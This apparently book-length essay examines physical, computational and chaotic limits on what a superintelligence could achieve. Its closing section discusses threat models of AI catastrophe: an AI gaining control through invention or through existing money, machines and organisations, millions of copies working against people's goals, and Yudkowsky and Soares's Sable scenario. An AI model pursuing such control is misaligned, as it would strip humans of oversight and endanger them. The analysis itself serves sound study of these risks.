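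Knowledge let people replace the Chilean deposits with air, but only by using energy. Simon himself called energy the "master resource" because people with enough of it can obtain most other things (Bradley, 2014). How far intelligence can stretch a supply of energy is therefore an important part of the dispute.

Most power stations burn fuel or split atoms to make heat, then turn some of the heat into work. In 1824 the engineer Sadi Carnot found the limit on how much. If the hot side of an engine is at temperature *T*ₕ and the cold side at *T*꜀, measured from absolute zero, the engine can turn at most this fraction of the heat into work:

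1 − *T*꜀/*T*ₕ

The rest has to leave through the cold side. Otherwise, the engine would reduce the total disorder of the world, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

A gas turbine may run at about 1,600 °C, or 1,873 kelvin, in surroundings of 300 kelvin. At most 1 − 300/1,873, or 84 per cent, of its heat can then become electricity. The best gas power stations reach about 64 per cent, so a perfect design at the same temperature would get only 1.3 times as much electricity from the fuel. Engineers can raise the limit with materials that survive greater heat, or avoid it with a fuel cell, which turns fuel into electricity without first making heat. But neither method can produce more energy than the fuel contains.

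Solar power has more room for improvement. The Sun's surface is at about 5,800 kelvin, which limits efficiency to 95 per cent, while good panels on the market turn roughly a quarter of sunlight into electricity. Better panels could produce nearly four times as much from the same area. Covering more ground would increase output even more, and that takes materials and labour rather than new physics.

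### What physics allows a computer

Computers are much further from their limits. Present chips use about three million times as much energy as Landauer's limit requires, if each operation erases ten bits. The limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a bit takes energy because the basic laws of motion never destroy information. If a computer resets a bit and keeps no copy, the record of whether it was 0 or 1 must pass into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

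Running a computer at a low temperature saves energy overall only in a cold place, such as deep space. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit at 3 kelvin is a hundredth of that at 300, but a computer on Earth would need a refrigerator to stay that cold. Even a perfect refrigerator releases 100 joules at 300 kelvin for each joule of heat it removes at 3 kelvin, so the total energy needed is the same as for erasing the bit at 300 kelvin.

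Reversible computing is a better way around Landauer's limit. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a reversible computer can carry out any calculation, so in principle it need not lose any energy as heat (Lloyd, *Ultimate physical limits to computation*). In practice, it would make errors, and correcting them means erasing the record of what went wrong, which releases heat. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) includes Landauer's limit in a model of self-improvement, where the AI's power supply and temperature limit the effort it can make at any moment.

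Memory has a limit too. Under the Bekenstein bound, a sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most 2π*ER*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Sandberg used the bound in the 1997 exchange with Naam to argue that technology cannot grow to infinity at a fixed date. The limit for a kilogram of matter in a litre is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, while a laptop of about that mass with a one-terabyte drive stores roughly 10¹³ bits.

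Lloyd calculates the physical limits of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy *E* to 2*E*/(πħ) elementary operations a second. If all the computer's mass became usable energy, it could do 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Its memory would hold about 10³¹ bits, far fewer than the Bekenstein bound allows, and would resemble a small piece of the Big Bang at nearly 600 million degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, clearing the errors would require some 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun.

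Lloyd also considers a computer made of ordinary solid matter. It could store about one bit per atom, or 10²⁵ bits in a kilogram, and perform some 10⁴⁰ operations a second. A good laptop performs perhaps 10¹⁷ if we count every elementary logical step. Even this more modest design would be about 10²³ times as fast as the laptop, but nobody knows how to build it or how to get data in and out quickly enough.

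### Size, speed and heat

Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, and no signal can go faster. Signals in ordinary glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of this speed, so better cables could make them at most about 1.5 times as fast. A message sent from London to New York and back takes just under 60 milliseconds on the fastest cable, and it can never take less than about 37.

This forces a large mind to choose between size and speed. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, notes that the human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds. A mind working at that speed could be up to about 30,000 kilometres across before delays slowed it down. If it thought a million times as fast, it would have to fit within 30 metres. A larger mind could give quick tasks to its separate parts and coordinate them slowly, as human brains do to some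 extent.

Sandberg then sketches three enormous computers. The one he calls Zeus is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. It could store up to 10⁴⁷ bits and perform 10⁴⁹ operations a second. But to stay at 4 kelvin, it could release only ten billion watts of heat, about the power output of ten large nuclear reactors. At that limit, it could erase 2.6 × 10³² bits a second, or one for roughly every 40 million billion operations, so nearly all its operations would have to be reversible.

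His second design, Uranos, is a swarm of machines around a star. It has far more energy than Zeus, but a signal takes 11 minutes on average to travel between distant parts. The third, Chronos, packs matter more densely than an atomic nucleus and could perform 10⁸⁵ operations a second. Building it would require collapsing a cluster of stars. Sandberg warns that software and mathematics may limit all three designs more tightly than physics does.

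### How much room is left

The distance between present technology and a physical limit shows how much improvement intelligence could bring at most:

| | Present technology | Limit | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity from heat at 1,600 °C | 64% | 84% | 1.3 times |
| Energy for a tonne of ammonia | 28 gigajoules | 19 gigajoules | 1.5 times |
| Signal speed in ordinary fibre | 200,000 km/s | 300,000 km/s | 1.5 times |
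| Operations per joule, erasing ten bits each | 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 million times |
| Operations a second in 1 kg of ordinary matter | 10¹⁷ | 10⁴⁰ | 10²³ times |
| Bits in 1 kg and 1 litre (Bekenstein bound) | 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10⁴² | 10²⁹ times |

The gap between current energy use and the physical minimum is small for industrial processes that engineers have been improving for a century, but immense for computing. A superintelligence could in principle think with far less energy than today's AI uses, but it would still need at least 19 gigajoules to make each tonne of ammonia.

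This helps settle an old dispute about the singularity. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) argues that we have little reason to expect the limits on intelligence to lie far above the human level. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) replies that the limits may be too distant to matter in practice. The reply is right about the known physical limits on computing power. Resch (2023), in *Limiting factor to the Intelligence Singularity?*, argues that these limits also limit intelligence. But nobody knows how much intelligence a given amount of computing could support, and growth might stop much sooner, at one of the other ceilings Ord lists.

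A large gap also doesn't mean that anyone can close it. For example, the least work needed to separate a kilogram of dissolved copper from seawater is about one megajoule, far less than mining companies now use to get a kilogram from ore. But seawater contains only about a quarter of a microgram of copper per litre, so extracting a kilogram would mean processing some four million tonnes of water. Lifting that much water by one metre takes about 39,000 megajoules. A clever design might use ocean currents to bring the water to a collector, but the collector would then need an enormous surface to catch the copper.

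### Extreme efficiency and its waste heat

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, asks what would happen if an AI did overcome nearly all such technical difficulties. Pueyo, an ecologist at the University of Barcelona, supports degrowth, a movement for a materially smaller economy with more sharing and redistribution. He imagines a superintelligence that works exactly as its makers intend, in an economy where governments hardly restrain markets. Competition then favours the firms that keep the most earnings and grow fastest.

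He grants Simon that, with extreme technology, firms could get much more from the same resources and build things that last longer. They could also recover metals scattered through the environment and manufacture substitutes for scarce plants and animals. All these shortages would then become a single shortage of energy.

But Pueyo expects new limits. Even if fusion or solar power from space made energy abundant, nearly all of it would end up as heat on Earth. People now use about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts from the Sun. If use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would rise roughly tenfold each century. After two centuries, the extra heat would equal about 1.7 per cent of the heat absorbed from the Sun. This would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C, according to the simplest formula, in which the heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature.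 After three centuries, the warming would be about 11 °C.

If energy use grew by 10 per cent a year, it would reach the same levels much sooner, in about 48 and 72 years. This is why Pueyo thinks limits would loosen just after a superintelligence appeared, but rapid growth could soon use up the gain. Improving efficiency does not change how much heat a given amount of energy finally becomes. People could avoid most of the problem by using sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, or by moving industry into space.

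Whether they would reach this limit depends on what they did with the savings. Pueyo expects an extreme rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes goods cheaper and people use so many more of them that total consumption rises. Ammonia fits this pattern. Plants use half as much energy per tonne as in the 1960s, but the world makes several times as many tonnes, though population growth explains part of the increase. A rebound doesn't always cancel out the savings. Britain's energy use has fallen by more than a quarter since the early 2000s while its economy has grown, although some of its factories moved abroad. Pueyo's result follows mainly from his assumption that firms seek growth above all and few laws stop them. He also accepts that online services could let the economy keep growing without using more materials or energy.

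### Whether a superintelligence's inventions would look familiar

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) think a superintelligence might refine the laws of physics but very probably wouldn't overturn the ones we know. It would have to get its energy from the Sun, the Earth or the Moon, and its heat engines would obey Carnot's formula. They therefore expect its power stations to be of kinds that humans had at least considered. Progress since 2023 has made the forecast in their title look far too confident, but this argument doesn't depend on it.

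Allyn-Feuer and Sanders support this with AlphaZero, the chess program that DeepMind announced in 2017. It learned without studying any human games and soon played far better than any person. Yet it rediscovered openings that people had used for centuries, and experts could understand most of its moves. They also estimate that starting without a queen would lower its playing strength by about 2,000 rating points, enough for a grandmaster to beat it reliably. They think superior intelligence can't make up for such a shortage of material.

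Later programs have done better than this estimate suggests. A version of the chess program Leela, trained specially to play without its queen, has beaten titled players in fast games. Skill can therefore make up for a large material disadvantage against a weaker opponent who is short of time. But it does so by exploiting the opponent's mistakes, and physical limits offer no equivalent.

Physical laws also leave more room for surprise than the rules of chess do. Bacteria in the roots of peas and beans use an enzyme to turn nitrogen into ammonia at ordinary temperature and pressure, a very different method from the one in Bosch's factory. A chemist in 1850 who understood the conservation of energy could have predicted that any such process would need energy, but not how either method would work. We can use physics to predict the minimum energy a superintelligence's inventions would need much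 more reliably than we can predict their design.

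## Problems that stay hard for any mind

Physics seems to allow a computer 10²³ times as fast as a good laptop. For some problems, even that computer would do little better than the laptop, because the work grows too quickly with the size of the problem.

Computational complexity is the study of this growth. Suppose a school writes its timetable by answering *n* yes-or-no questions, such as whether chemistry meets on Monday. Each of its rules lists acceptable answers to three of the questions, and the timetable has to match at least one of the three. Computer scientists call this kind of problem 3-SAT. The obvious method is to try every combination of answers. Each extra question doubles the number of combinations, so the cost grows as 2ⁿ. For many other problems, the cost grows only as *n*² or *n*³:

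| Size (*n*) | *n*² steps | *n*³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At a billion steps a second, 2⁵⁰ steps take 13 days and 2¹⁰⁰ take 40 trillion years. If the number of steps grows as *n*³, a computer 10²³ times as fast can solve a problem 46 million times as large in the same time. But if it grows as 2ⁿ, the faster computer can handle only 76 more questions. Solving much larger problems of this second kind requires a better method, which may not exist.

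### Proved limits and suspected ones

A lower bound is a proof that no method can solve a problem with less than a certain amount of resources. Sorting five cards by comparing two at a time is a simple example. The cards can start in any of 120 orders, and each comparison has two possible results, so six comparisons can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 orders. Any such method therefore sometimes needs at least seven comparisons. But the proof applies only to methods that compare cards. Someone sorting numbered cards can put each one in a numbered slot without comparing any two.

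For most hard problems, nobody has a useful lower bound. 3-SAT belongs to NP because checking a proposed solution takes little time. It is also NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, since computer scientists know how to translate all of them into 3-SAT. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is also NP-hard, as are thousands of other problems. People have found no fast method for any of them, and most experts believe that none exists, but this question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

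The question was still open in late November 2026, after AI had settled its closest counterpart in algebra. 张 (2026) reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Anthropic and OpenAI had published proofs about four hours apart. The proofs concern a quantity called the permanent. For a grid of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, both have an enormous number of terms, but the minus signs in the determinant make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find it for an *n*-by-*n* grid in about *n*³ steps. The proofs show that no method built from additions and multiplications can find the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of *n*.

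Even this leaves a wide gap between the proved minimum and the best known method. Aaronson notes that the minimum grows more slowly than an exponential, while the method takes about 2ⁿ steps. Varun Kanade, an Oxford researcher cited by 张, thinks resolving P versus NP itself will need new mathematics.

### Naam's argument against a sudden leap

Ramez Naam, whose 1997 list of physical constraints began the exchange with Yudkowsky, later argued in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that complexity makes a sudden leap to superintelligence unlikely, using chemistry as his example. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, but exact calculations remain impractical for anything with more than a few electrons. Chemists use approximations instead, and even the fastest of these require computation that grows with the square of the system's size.

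Naam then supposes that designing a mind is a problem of the same kind. Say a team with an intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2, and the work needed to design a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. The AI can do twice as much design work as the team, so it can build a successor √2 times as intelligent, at 2.83. The next AI has an intelligence of 3.36, and the one after that 3.67. The gains shrink from 41 per cent to 19 and then 9, and intelligence never passes 4, twice that of the first AI.

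The arithmetic is right, but the ceiling depends heavily on how fast difficulty is assumed to grow with intelligence. If difficulty grew as intelligence to the power of 1.5, the ceiling would be 8 times the team's intelligence, and at a power of 1.1 it would be 2,048 times. Nobody has measured this power or has a scale of intelligence on which to measure it. Naam offers the power of 2 only as an analogy with chemistry.

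In the model, every AI also has the same computers and the same amount of time. With 100 times the computing, the ceiling at a power of 2 rises from 4 to 400. The essayist Gwern objects to this assumption in *Complexity no Bar to AI* because an intelligent agent can acquire more resources. Gwern also criticizes an earlier version of Naam's text, in which the AI's successor would be only 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI itself. That figure was wrong because the AI could copy itself, and Naam's updated figures avoid the mistake.

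Naam points to Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors. These then help to design the next ones, yet the time between doublings stayed roughly constant. This is a good example of feedback without an explosion. But the computers got faster while the engineers' brains stayed the same, so the case is weaker evidence about an AI that can improve all of itself.

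In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh argues partly from computational complexity. Even exponential growth in computing power can't keep up with problems whose computing requirements grow faster than exponentially, and no amount of growth makes an unsolvable problem solvable. Both points are correct, and they show that a superintelligence would fail at some problems. But humans fail at the same problems, so we can't infer from this alone how far a superintelligence could get ahead of people.

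### Approximate answers, typical cases and different problems

Gwern reconstructs the argument from complexity as a series of claims. Most tasks an intelligent agent faces are in difficult complexity classes, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Solving a slightly larger problem brings a slightly larger reward, and small rewards have small consequences in the long run. Gwern thinks every one of these claims is doubtful or false.

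One weakness is that NP-hardness concerns exact answers, and people can often manage with approximate ones. By 2007 researchers had found a round trip through 1,904,711 of the world's cities and towns that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible. According to Gwern's figures, the largest such problem they had solved exactly had 85,900 cities.

NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, and the cases people meet are often much easier. One program for solving 3-SAT and similar problems planned a set of satellite operations in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate the planning problem into that form. The problem had almost 20 million yes-or-no variables and 70 million rules. Trying every combination would have been hopeless, but the program never had to go back and change a choice.

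An agent can also make a problem easier by changing it. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, so the owners put barcodes on the floor. Protein folding, which Naam lists among the hard problems of biology, was simplified in a similar way. AlphaFold predicts only a protein's final shape, not how its atoms move. Natural proteins also fold reliably, unlike the worst cases a mathematician could design.

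Gwern makes the same point with a parable about worms in a manure heap, who debate whether a much more intelligent worm could exist. One argues that finding the best way through a maze gets exponentially harder as the maze grows, so a bigger brain would hardly be worth having. A week later, a developer buys the farm and flattens the heap, without anyone having to solve a larger maze. Like Conitzer's stories about ants, the parable works because readers already know what the more intelligent creatures can do.

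These replies refute the claim that complexity makes intelligence nearly useless, but each has limits. Approximation is easy for some problems and hard for others. If the school answers its timetable questions at random, it will satisfy about seven-eighths of the rules on average, because each rule involves three questions and only one of the eight possible combinations of answers breaks it. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee noticeably more than this, even when a perfect timetable exists.

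Typical cases can also be hard, and engineers who design encryption look for such problems. Gwern answers that spies seldom attack the mathematics. The US National Security Agency has intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs in them, tapped cables, and obtained keys by legal order. An AI might do the same, but these methods need access to the machines, cables or people involved, which a well-guarded system may not provide.

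Human programmers already use all these tricks. They have found a world tour within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible, so a superintelligence given the same cities could not shorten it by more than that. It might find a way to make some of the journeys unnecessary, but then its advantage would come from changing the problem.

### Small advantages and finished games

Small improvements can still matter a lot when agents compete. Gwern points out that a shipping company's profits may be only a few per cent of its revenue, so a saving of 1 or 2 per cent could put it well ahead of its rivals. Small advantages also accumulate. A player with a 55 per cent chance of winning each round of a contest has an 84 per cent chance of winning most of 101 rounds, and about a 99.9 per cent chance of winning most of 1,001.

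The calculation assumes many independent rounds. In a single round, the better player still loses 45 per cent of the time. The advantage also matters only against an opponent. A shipping firm can take a rival's customers by being 1 per cent more efficient, but a drug that works 1 per cent better does not cure a disease.

In some games, even a superintelligence could not beat a perfect opponent. In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved that checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Their program cannot lose, so a superintelligence could at best draw with it. Against people, a superintelligence might win more often than the program does by steering them into positions where they tend to make mistakes.

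Walsh and Roman Yampolskiy, who replied to him in *The Singularity May Be Near*, disagreed about how far away the limits on intelligence are. The answer probably depends on the kind of intellectual work. A program reached the limit in checkers almost twenty years ago, but nobody knows where the limit is in designing software or drugs.

### The exact cost of multiplying matrices

Matrix multiplication is a rare case where we know both how much computation better thinking has eliminated and the point beyond which no more can be eliminated. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for example when they run AI models. When two *n*-by-*n* matrices are multiplied by the method students learn, each of the *n*² numbers in the answer takes *n* multiplications, so the total number of multiplications grows as *n*³.

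When two matrices are each cut into four blocks, the ordinary method of multiplying them takes eight block multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to combine the blocks so that seven are enough. Repeating his method inside each block makes the number of arithmetic operations for *n* × *n* matrices grow as *n*^2.81, because 2^2.81 is about 7. By 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371.

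OpenAI's models then reduced it to 2.258 in September 2026 and to 9/4, or 2.25, in October. For two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, and leaving out constant factors, the progress looks like this:

| Method | Exponent | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 1 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 170 billion |
| Best by 2024 | 2.371 | 3 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |

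OpenAI's October proof showed that such methods exist but did not construct them. Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) constructs them in Strassen's style, using fixed schemes for multiplying blocks, with exponents as close to 9/4 as one likes. A scheme that reached exactly 9/4 with 16 rows and columns of blocks would need 512 block multiplications, where the ordinary method uses 4,096. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026), Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam extended the result to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. They also proved that this approach cannot get below 9/4, but left open whether a different one might.

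On 24 November OpenAI proved that no method of multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that this surprised many researchers, who had expected the exponent to be 2. The proof assumes that a method with a lower exponent exists and derives a contradiction. Such a method could repeatedly shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than the minimum size established by a separate proof. OpenAI checked the exponent in Lean, and other mathematicians are already building on it. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) uses it to settle further questions about how much computation is needed when calculations are combined.

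Human and then artificial intelligence lowered the exponent from 3 to 9/4, and no intelligence can lower it further for multiplying any two large matrices exactly by ordinary arithmetic. A superintelligence could still design faster chips, reduce the constant factors or find a way to avoid the multiplication. According to Maier, the new result doesn't speed up practical computing at all, because it concerns how the number of operations grows, not how long they take on a real machine.

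The proof also covers only the full product of arbitrary matrices. If most of their entries are zero, or if someone needs only part of the answer, there may be a method that takes less computation. In October, an AI used the second exception to break a supposed barrier elsewhere in computer science.

### Barriers that fell and saved almost nothing

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero, such as −7, 2 and 5. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps. After decades of trying to find a much faster method, computer scientists hypothesized that nobody could reduce the exponent below 2. They then showed that many other problems were at least as hard, so a much faster method for any of them would also give one for 3SUM.

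In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted the hypothesis with a method that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. Claude discovered the central algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended. It finds selected entries of a matrix product in fewer steps than writing out the whole product would take. The same algorithm lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

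For a billion numbers, *n*² is 10¹⁸ steps, or about 32 years at a billion steps a second. The new exponent of 1.9992 cuts this by 1.6 per cent, or about six months, if we ignore constant factors. The paper's slightly better exponent of 1.998, for a version of the problem with real numbers, saves about 4 per cent. Halving the work with an exponent of 1.9992 would require a list of some 10³⁷⁶ numbers, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real program using the new algorithm would probably be slower than one using the textbook method, because the new algorithm has more overhead.

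Disproving a supposed barrier can therefore save almost no computing time. The saving may grow, as it did for matrix multiplication after Strassen's first improvement, but nobody can yet say how far, because nobody has proved a minimum running time for 3SUM close to the new exponent.

How the AI found the algorithm is better evidence for the power of thought than the saving is. The method modifies one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, using an identity that Arnold Schönhage had published the year before. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. The reductions that connect this algorithm to 3SUM are more recent, but most of the pieces had been in print for years, and putting them together required a new idea but no new experiments.

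Two new algorithms disproved the more famous Exponential Time Hypothesis the same month. The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow at least as fast as 2^(ε*n*) for some fixed number ε above zero. OpenAI announced a faster method on 26 October. The next day, Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented one that Claude had found and Anthropic had formalised in Lean. Both methods reduce the exponent in 2ⁿ from *n* to roughly *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*).

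That fraction shrinks very slowly. Even with the most generous constant factor, and taking logarithms to base 2, the new exponent is no smaller than *n* at 65,536 variables, where log *n* is 16 and both log log *n* and √(log *n*) are 4. It falls to half of *n* at 2²⁵⁶ variables, about a thousandth of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The real constants are far worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) improved several parts of Anthropic's method but still estimated that it would start to beat existing programs on general 3-SAT only at around 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables. Majdoddin also proved that no method built on the same plan, however well tuned, can gain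 anything below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so a practical version would need a new idea.

Computer scientists had based hundreds of lower bounds on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many of these bounds survive in a slightly weaker form. The proofs rely on an older conjecture from 1990, which allows the time needed to solve 3-SAT to grow more slowly than 2^(ε*n*) but not as slowly as, say, 2^(*n*^0.99). The new algorithms don't contradict it. This too is only a conjecture, and Brunner and colleagues list weaker ones to use if it turns out to be false.

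Until that autumn, experts had overestimated the minimum computation needed for 3SUM and 3-SAT, and many had underestimated it for matrix multiplication. So when someone uses complexity theory to argue that a superintelligence could not do something, it matters a great deal whether the limit has been proved. An AI may well refute an unproved limit, though that won't necessarily help anyone solve a problem of a realistic size.

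### Prediction and chaos

Chaos makes some problems hard in a different way, because tiny errors in the data grow. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has used pinball to explain how this limits prediction.

Suppose a ball bounces off a round post when their centres are 20 millimetres apart, then travels 90 millimetres to the next post. If the ball arrives 0.1 millimetres to the side of where we expected, it meets the curve of the post at a slightly different angle, and its new direction is wrong by about 0.01 radians, or half a degree. Over the next 90 millimetres, this adds 0.9 millimetres to the error, bringing it to 1 millimetre.

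If every bounce multiplies the error by ten, an error of 0.1 millimetres becomes 10 centimetres after three bounces, and we can't tell which post the ball will hit next. Measuring its position ten times as precisely lets us predict only one more bounce, and measuring it a million times as precisely only six more, however intelligent the forecaster is. This is exponential growth again, but in the precision required instead of the number of computing steps.

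Quantum mechanics eventually makes the forecast impossible, because no one can know both the position and the speed of a ball exactly. For an 80-gram ball that bounces every tenth of a second, the uncertainty in position is at least about 10⁻¹⁷ metres. After about 15 bounces, the error grows to a centimetre. In a real machine, vibrations and moving air would spoil the forecast sooner.

The weather is chaotic, and many meteorologists put the limit for detailed forecasts at around two weeks. Better satellites, computers and methods have extended the useful range of forecasts by roughly a day per decade. An AI could bring forecasts closer to the limit, but it could not predict whether it will rain in London on a given afternoon next year.

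However, chaos limits only some kinds of prediction. Nobody can predict where one pinball will end up, but after watching a thousand balls we can estimate quite accurately how many will go down the left side. Similarly, we can reliably predict that winter will be colder than summer. Many important systems, such as bridges and most chemical reactions in a factory, aren't chaotic in any way that affects their users.

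### Steering what nobody can predict

An agent that can act on a system may be able to get the result it wants without a long forecast. Gwern quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's summary of the mathematician John von Neumann's view: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." A pinball player, for example, doesn't need to know where the ball will be after 15 bounces, because the player can redirect it with the flippers.

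Repeated correction can control a bouncing ball for longer than anyone could predict its path. Suppose a machine measures the ball to within 0.1 millimetres after every bounce and nudges it back on course. The error grows to about 1 millimetre by the next bounce, when the machine corrects it again. The machine can keep the ball near its planned path for a hundred bounces, although no forecaster could predict more than about 15. Similarly, a broom balanced on one hand is unstable, but a person can keep it upright for minutes by watching it and moving their hand.

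Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to steer, because the effects of small pushes grow as quickly as small errors. In the 1980s NASA used the combined gravity of the Earth and the Moon to send an old spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel. Engineers could calculate which small push would work because the spacecraft's path was predictable over the time they needed.

That condition limits the reply, because to choose a push that will send the pinball to a particular post ten bounces later, the player has to know the ball's path that far ahead. If the player can predict only three bounces, each push is useful for about three bounces, and then the player has to measure and push again. A late correction is also much harder, because three bounces after the measurement, an error of 0.1 millimetres has already grown to 10 centimetres.

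Steering therefore needs sensors, some way of pushing, and enough speed to act before the error gets too large. A player can steer a pinball because the machine is small and has flippers. The atmosphere has a mass of about five million billion tonnes, and a disturbance anywhere in it can alter a storm on the other side of the world some weeks later. In about 1950, von Neumann gave the lecture that Dyson was summarising. More than 75 years later, people forecast storms far better, but nobody can steer one. A superintelligence might calculate the right pushes if it had enough measurements, but someone would have to build the instruments to measure the air and the machines to move it.

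In markets and politics, other agents are also trying to influence the outcome. Someone who wants a certain party to win an election can campaign for it without being able to predict the result, but opponents will notice and respond. An intelligent agent may plan better responses in turn, but its success would depend on its share of influence over the outcome as well as on how well it planned.

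## Whether an AI must overcome limits to cause a catastrophe

An AI could gain influence by inventing something nobody else has, or by getting control of money, machines and organisations that already exist. People who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, cite both possibilities, although the two require very different beliefs about what intelligence can do.

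In the invention argument, an AI starts with little besides its intelligence and an internet connection. It designs a decisive technology, such as the molecular factories in Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, and gets it built before anyone can react. This could happen only if such a technology is possible and the AI can develop it quickly, with few experiments.

The existing-means argument assumes that companies and governments have chosen to use AI almost everywhere. Amodei's definition of powerful AI, for example, includes access to every tool that a person working online has. Millions of copies might write software, run factories, move money and advise officials. If their goals conflict with people's, or if a few people turn them against everyone else, they could do enormous harm without discovering anything new.

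The usual objections to superintelligence affect the two arguments differently:

| Objection | Invention argument | Existing-means argument |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments take time | Delays the new technology, perhaps by years | Little effect, because the machines already work |
| Physics sets hard limits | Fatal if the technology would break one | No effect |
| Chaos limits prediction | Rules out plans that need long, exact forecasts | Small effect, because AI can correct its course as it goes |
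| Humans can understand anything, given time | Helps only if people see the design early enough | People may understand what is happening and still be unable to stop it |
| Organisations change slowly | Little effect if the AI needs few people | Delays the whole process |

Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* objects that no amount of superintelligence could simulate material objects well enough to replace building and testing them. This is a problem for the argument that AI will produce new machines within days, but not for the argument that AI could be dangerous by running the machines we have. A discussion at Understanding AI also mixes up the two arguments. One participant worries about millions of AI copies working day and night towards a shared goal. The other answers that even a million fast AIs would have to wait for somebody to build and test their new rocket. That is true,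 but the copies might not need a new rocket to cause a catastrophe.

A weakness of the existing-means argument is that AI depends on people to run power stations and make chips. An AI that killed everyone before robots could do this work would soon stop running. The argument therefore supports a loss of control better than it supports extinction, because an AI could control people while depending on them, as rulers always have. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats these as separate outcomes. People could lose control gradually, by delegating more and more decisions until they could not realistically take them back. Extinction needs a further explanation of why people scattered across the world would all die.

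### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for extinction

The best-known case for expecting extinction is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Developers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, so they can't choose exactly which goals it ends up with. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with almost any unusual set of goals would have other uses for the matter and energy that keep people alive, and would win any conflict with them. They conclude that everyone will die if anyone builds one with present methods, and that governments should stop it from being built anywhere.

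Limits matter most to the claim that people would lose to an AI. The book's story of Sable, an imaginary AI, combines both arguments, because Sable first gets money, computers and human helpers by ordinary means and develops new technology later. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the book's companion website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power.

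*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* also accepts that minds a thousand times as fast as ours might not produce technology a thousand times as fast. Its example is a shopping trip on horseback. Switching to a car would shorten the ride but not the time spent choosing groceries.

They think this constraint is weaker than it seems, because better thinking reduces the need for experiments. Engineers can rarely repair a space probe, so they plan it carefully and give it instruments that can carry out experiments nobody has thought of yet. An AI might also skip some tests by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true, though this works only if one of them is true.

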